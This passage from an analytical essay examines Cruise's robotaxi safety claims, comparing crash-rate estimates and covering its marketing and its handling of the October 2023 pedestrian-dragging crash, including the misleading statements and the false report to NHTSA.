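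This is the best outside figure for Cruise, but it may be too low. Cruise reported 36 crashes in its first million miles and 27 in the next 3 million, so its crash rate apparently fell by three-quarters within months. The cars may have improved, but some reports may also have been missing from the DMV's public files. Teoh and colleagues later found 112 driverless Cruise crashes in NHTSA's data after removing duplicates. Their count includes other cities and two more months of driving, which explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

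Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA adviser, calculated a rate between Lee's and the one from Chen and Shladover. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives her figures for December 2021 to November 2023 and reports that the differences were not statistically significant.

| Source | Cruise driving counted | Cruise crashes per million miles | Human rate used for comparison |
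|---|---|---|---|
| SFMTA | Paid permit, to February 2023 | 57 | None per mile |
| Chen and Shladover | Paid rides, to August 2023 | 63.9 | 15.5 (Uber) |
| Chen and Shladover | Free rides, to August 2023 | 58.6 | 15.5 (Uber) |
| Lee | All driverless reports, to August 2023 | About 16 | About 4 (police-reported crashes) |
| Land Line, on Cummings | Testing and paid service, to November 2023 | Up to 30 | 14 (ridehail), 2.2 (all drivers) |

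Ignoring minor contacts can reduce the reporting problem. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, kept only crashes they judged possibly reportable to police. They found 32 involving driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco, but didn't calculate a rate because Cruise hadn't published the necessary mileage.

Cruise's crash rate can still be roughly estimated. The company had about 4 million driverless miles in San Francisco in late August 2023 and stopped driverless service in October. If it finished with 5 or 6 million, its 32 crashes amount to about 5 or 6 per million miles. That is more than twice the rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area, who had 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles on comparable roads. Cruise would have needed more than 13 million miles to match the human rate with 32 crashes.

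I don't think this proves that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers in the city. The human rate covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, and California's records omit many crashes that only damage property. But the same researchers, using the same kind of reports, put Waymo's 2023 rate in San Francisco at 2.44. That comparison doesn't depend on a human benchmark, and it suggests that Cruise's cars crashed about twice as often as Waymo's.

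### Crashes that a better driver might avoid

Lee reached a similar view of the two companies by looking at what happened in each crash. Waymo's clear mistakes were low-speed contacts with objects or parked cars. Cruise's included hitting a bus and cutting off another vehicle. Five vehicles, including a fire truck with its siren on, had also run red lights and hit Cruise cars, and two cyclists had run stop signs and hit Cruise cars. Waymo had no crashes like these in about 2 million miles.

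If both companies' cars faced the same risk per mile, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all seven crashes involved Cruise. Cruise also drove more at night and less in quiet suburbs, so the contrast is suggestive at most. But Lee had a reason to think it might be real. Waymo had simulated fatal crashes near Phoenix with its software replacing the driver who hadn't initiated the crash, and the software avoided 82 percent of them. Cruise's "primary contributor" measure doesn't capture a driver's ability to anticipate other people's mistakes, so a car that never causes a crash but often fails to avoid one would get a perfect score.

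Other vehicles had struck the robotaxi from behind in nearly half of the 200 or so crashes Cummings studied, about twice the share among human drivers. She thought many of these robotaxis had braked suddenly for objects that weren't there. If so, the usual assumption that the following driver is at fault would understate the robotaxis' responsibility.

The high share is weak evidence by itself, because a car that rarely hits anything will be the one struck in a larger share of its crashes. Being struck from behind was later one of Waymo's most common kinds of crash, but Teoh and colleagues estimated that it happened to Waymo 40 percent less often per mile than to human drivers. Chance could explain that difference. There is no equivalent rate for Cruise.

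Lee concluded that Waymo was already safer than human drivers and that Cruise probably was too, though he considered Cruise "a closer call" and said more data could change his mind. His conclusion was reasonable in September 2023, and much more cautious than Cruise's full-page advertisement, which claimed 92 percent fewer collisions.

### What Waymo's later record adds

In January 2026, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) still answered "We Don't Know". Six months later, IIHS researchers published the strongest independent evidence on the question. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that people might have reported to the police in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a statistical range of 60 to 75 percent, and its injury crash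 rate was 81 percent lower. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that on a limited scale these cars "are safer than human drivers".

Waymo's results in the study support the broad idea behind Cruise's campaign, that a computer can crash much less often than people do. They don't yet show whether it has fewer fatal crashes. Human drivers in the study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about one over the miles it drove. It was in none, but that would happen by chance about a third of the time even if its rate were the same as theirs.

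The result also can't be applied to Cruise's cars. Waymo used different software and had driven 20 million miles in road tests by 2020, when Cruise had driven 2 million. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other companies. Most of Waymo's miles also came after the advertisement and outside San Francisco. Within San Francisco, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was only 35 percent for the whole period. In 2023, the year Cruise ran its campaign there, Waymo had 2.44 crashes per million miles in the city and human drivers had 2.72.

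## Outreach to city audiences, and the message after the October 2023 crash

Cruise used a much gentler tone with potential passengers than with newspaper readers. In 2021 it made a short video about Poppy, a car with a personality, which had delivered meals around San Francisco during the pandemic. In 2022 it shifted its outreach to riders.

### Riders and a road safety charity

Cruise aimed its 2022 video campaign, "Cruise As You Are", partly at women. Digiday's *How Cruise is marketing robotaxis as it expands beyond Silicon Valley* describes three of the videos, including one in which a woman out alone at night gets into the back seat and falls asleep. In another, a mother and daughter hold hands without touching the steering wheel. Amy Kepler, a marketing director at Cruise, said the company's research had found that women were less likely than men to ride in a driverless car, but that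 some felt safer in one than with a stranger driving.

This argument is easier to defend than the one in the July 2023 advertisement because it doesn't require Cruise to compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. A passenger who dislikes being alone with a driver she doesn't know can avoid that by riding in a driverless car.

Cruise paid creators on TikTok and Instagram to promote the campaign, but wouldn't disclose its media budget. It also partnered with the San Francisco Giants baseball team and the city's modern art museum, SFMOMA, and covered some cars in colourful illustrations. Digiday doesn't report what the partners told their own audiences, or whether Cruise paid them. Cruise had advertised very little before. Kantar, which tracks advertising, put Cruise's spending at $161 for the first half of 2022, compared with $129,000 for Waymo.

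There is no sign that any of this changed public opinion. Wahba (2023), in *The CEO of GM's Cruise thinks driverless cars will rule the road*, cited a March 2023 poll by the American Automobile Association in which 68 percent of Americans were afraid of riding in a self-driving car, up from 55 percent a year earlier. The poll was national and Cruise served only a few cities, so it can't show that the campaign failed either.

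Cruise's executives expected the rides to win people over. Prashanthi Raman, who ran government affairs, told Barrett (2023), in *Cruise says its autonomous vehicles can save thousands of lives*, that first-time riders were back on their phones within two minutes. She may well be right, but those riders had already chosen to get in, and a 2022 Pew survey found that 63 percent of American adults would not. A pleasant ride also does little to win over people outside the car, such as bus passengers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

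With road safety groups, Cruise again emphasized the dangers of human driving. On 30 June 2023, two weeks before the advertisement, it announced a partnership with Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) to promote safety education and advocacy. In the announcement, published by MADD (2023), the charity's president, Tess Rowland, offered Fourth of July drinkers a ride with technology that is "never even a little tipsy, high, or drowsy". Cruise's Mariah Ray said that autonomous vehicles "can and will save lives". Neither cited Cruise's collision percentages, and the announcement mentions no payment between Cruise and MADD.

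Drunk driving is the strongest example for Cruise's argument. It kills more than 13,000 Americans a year, nearly a third of all road deaths, and a computer can't drive drunk. But a robotaxi ride prevents drunk driving only if the passenger would otherwise have driven drunk, and not if they would have taken an Uber.

### Vogt's answer to the complaints

Kristine Boyden, Cruise's chief communications officer in 2022, told Digiday that the company didn't "move fast and break things". She believed the "trust race" was in some ways more important than the race to develop the technology. Over the following year, Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, increasingly treated public distrust as other people's mistake.

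Vogt's best-known line, "Humans are so bad at driving", came in the March 2023 interview with Wahba and was about traffic jams. Wahba had asked whether robotaxis would just replace one kind of car with another, and Vogt blamed congestion on drivers who set off slowly at green lights or slow down to stare at accidents. He also talked about safety in the interview, saying that distracted driving killed a football stadium's worth of Americans every year. A stadium's worth is closer to the number who die on the roads from all causes.

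Vogt also said Cruise's "biggest competitive obsession" was human-driven rides, and "that's the behavior we've got to change". So when Cruise called humans terrible drivers in July, it was disparaging its main competitor as well as making a point about public safety.

The complaints grew in August, within days of the CPUC's vote to expand the service. Cruise cars stalled in traffic after a music festival. Then, shortly after 10 p.m. on 17 August, a fire truck with its lights and siren on hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light. An ambulance took away the car's passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). The next day the California DMV, which was investigating several "concerning incidents", told Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at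 night.

Cruise agreed to halve its fleet but did not change its message. In a statement carried in Highways News' *San Francisco*, a spokesperson pointed out that more than a hundred people die on American roads every day and said it was "clear that Cruise positively impacts overall road safety". The advertisement had also gone from the national death toll to Cruise's own record.

In September, Vogt told the *Washington Post* that "anything that we do differently than humans is being sensationalized". Jalopnik's *Cruise CEO Thinks The Robotaxi Hate Is 'Overblown'* quotes him calling for an end to the "double standard" by which a robotaxi that stops short or strays into a bike lane causes an outcry, while a human driver who does the same goes unnoticed. He had a point about attention, since nobody keeps a public tally of human drivers who block a lane for fifteen minutes. But the law favoured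 robotaxis, because police could ticket only human drivers for moving violations.

On 20 September, Vogt told a technology conference that any city "serious about safety" should be "rolling out the red carpet" for driverless cars. He also said that "we cannot expect perfection", Mission Local (2023) reported. The city's transport agencies had already written to NHTSA, "We do not expect perfection", in a letter that Barrett quoted in April.

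Vogt said at the same event that the crash data Cruise already gave regulators showed self-driving cars "beating humans" on safety. Those reports couldn't show that without a human benchmark, and Cruise didn't publish its own until a week later. SFist reported that he also argued "the people have spoken", because the CPUC had received far more letters for the cars than against them. Letters to a regulator are a poor measure of public opinion, since companies and their allies can organise them.

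### The crash of 2 October

Much of what is known about the crash and its aftermath comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Cruise filed it with the CPUC in January 2024, with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent attached (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which had barely begun to brake when it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

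The Cruise car stopped briefly, then moved again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Its laser sensors had detected only her raised leg just before the impact, so its software recorded a collision from the side. For a side collision, the software was designed to pull the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault.

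The worst crash in Cruise's history would probably not have counted against the company under the measure behind its 92 percent claim, because the Nissan's driver, who fled, was more to blame. But that measure doesn't cover what a car does after a collision.

### The statement Cruise did not update

The first news reports blamed Cruise alone. The fire department had announced that it rescued a woman from beneath an autonomous vehicle, but had not mentioned the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video showing the Nissan's part in the crash, and its leaders became preoccupied with correcting the story. "We are under siege," Raman wrote to a colleague that night.

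At 12:53 a.m. Cruise published a statement saying the Nissan had caused the accident. According to Luu, Vogt and Aaron McLear, the vice president for communications, had edited it heavily. Staff also showed reporters a slowed-down video that ended around the moment the Cruise car reached the woman, and told them on background that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee, apart from a contractor at the scene, knew that night about the dragging.

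At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, he replied, "I believe so." More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed it. By 6:28 staff had a 45-second video showing the dragging.

Senior leaders met at 6:45 and considered changing the public statement. They left it unchanged because, one person recalled, Cruise would "lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Communications staff kept showing reporters the shorter video and repeating the line about a complete stop well into the afternoon, and CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published it. McLear later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

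On 5 October a Forbes reporter who had heard about the dragging from a city politician asked Cruise about it. Cruise chose not to address the question, and Forbes published the story the next day. The line about a complete stop stayed in Cruise's prepared material until 13 October, when a company lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this." Vogt described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, three weeks after he and his colleagues had discussed it and 21 minutes after the DMV suspended the company's permits.

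### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. It concluded that the evidence so far "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise tried to mislead regulators. On 3 October, staff played or tried to play the full video for the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, but Wood's home internet kept failing. Nobody told the officials about the dragging, and DMV officials maintained that they never saw that part. When the video played properly for city transport, police and fire officials that afternoon, they noticed the dragging and asked about it.

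Quinn Emanuel's best evidence against a cover-up is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon. But one employee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask." The firm thought this relief didn't prove an earlier intention to deceive, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

A later criminal case complicates that conclusion. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The case concerned the written crash report of 3 October, which left out the dragging even though NHTSA required details of what happened after a crash. Quinn Emanuel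 had attributed the omission to a paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging, and to lawyers who barely supervised him. The announcement doesn't identify who at Cruise had the intent, but Cruise's admission is stronger evidence about intent than its own law firm's provisional finding.

The evidence that Cruise deceived the press is stronger than the evidence that it deceived regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argued that Cruise misled the public, that it did so intentionally at some point, and that the law firm was "pulling its punches" in its conclusion. The timeline supports Smith, because senior communications staff knew that the car had moved again while their team was still telling reporters that it had stopped. Luu partly defends Cruise, arguing that such behaviour is normal in the technology industry and that most large companies would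 probably have disclosed less. The statement was still misleading, though industry norms may explain why Cruise's leaders thought they could leave it uncorrected.

Quinn Emanuel doesn't mention the July advertisement or link Cruise's conduct in October to the campaign. Any link is an inference, but some evidence supports it. When Vogt learned on the morning of 3 October that the car had moved after the impact, he suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". Three weeks later he asked the DMV's director whether the agency really wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident". Both times he compared a human driver's fault with a computer's, as the campaign had. But the early reports had blamed the wrong car, and any company would have wanted to correct them, even if it had never advertised its safety.

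### The end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, the day General Motors reported its quarterly earnings (Fortune, 2024). The agency cited both the car's behaviour after the impact and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023). It then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

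When Cruise released the law firm's findings in January 2024, it still cited the more than 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. But it now said only that autonomous vehicles could significantly reduce collisions "over time", and gave no percentages. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.
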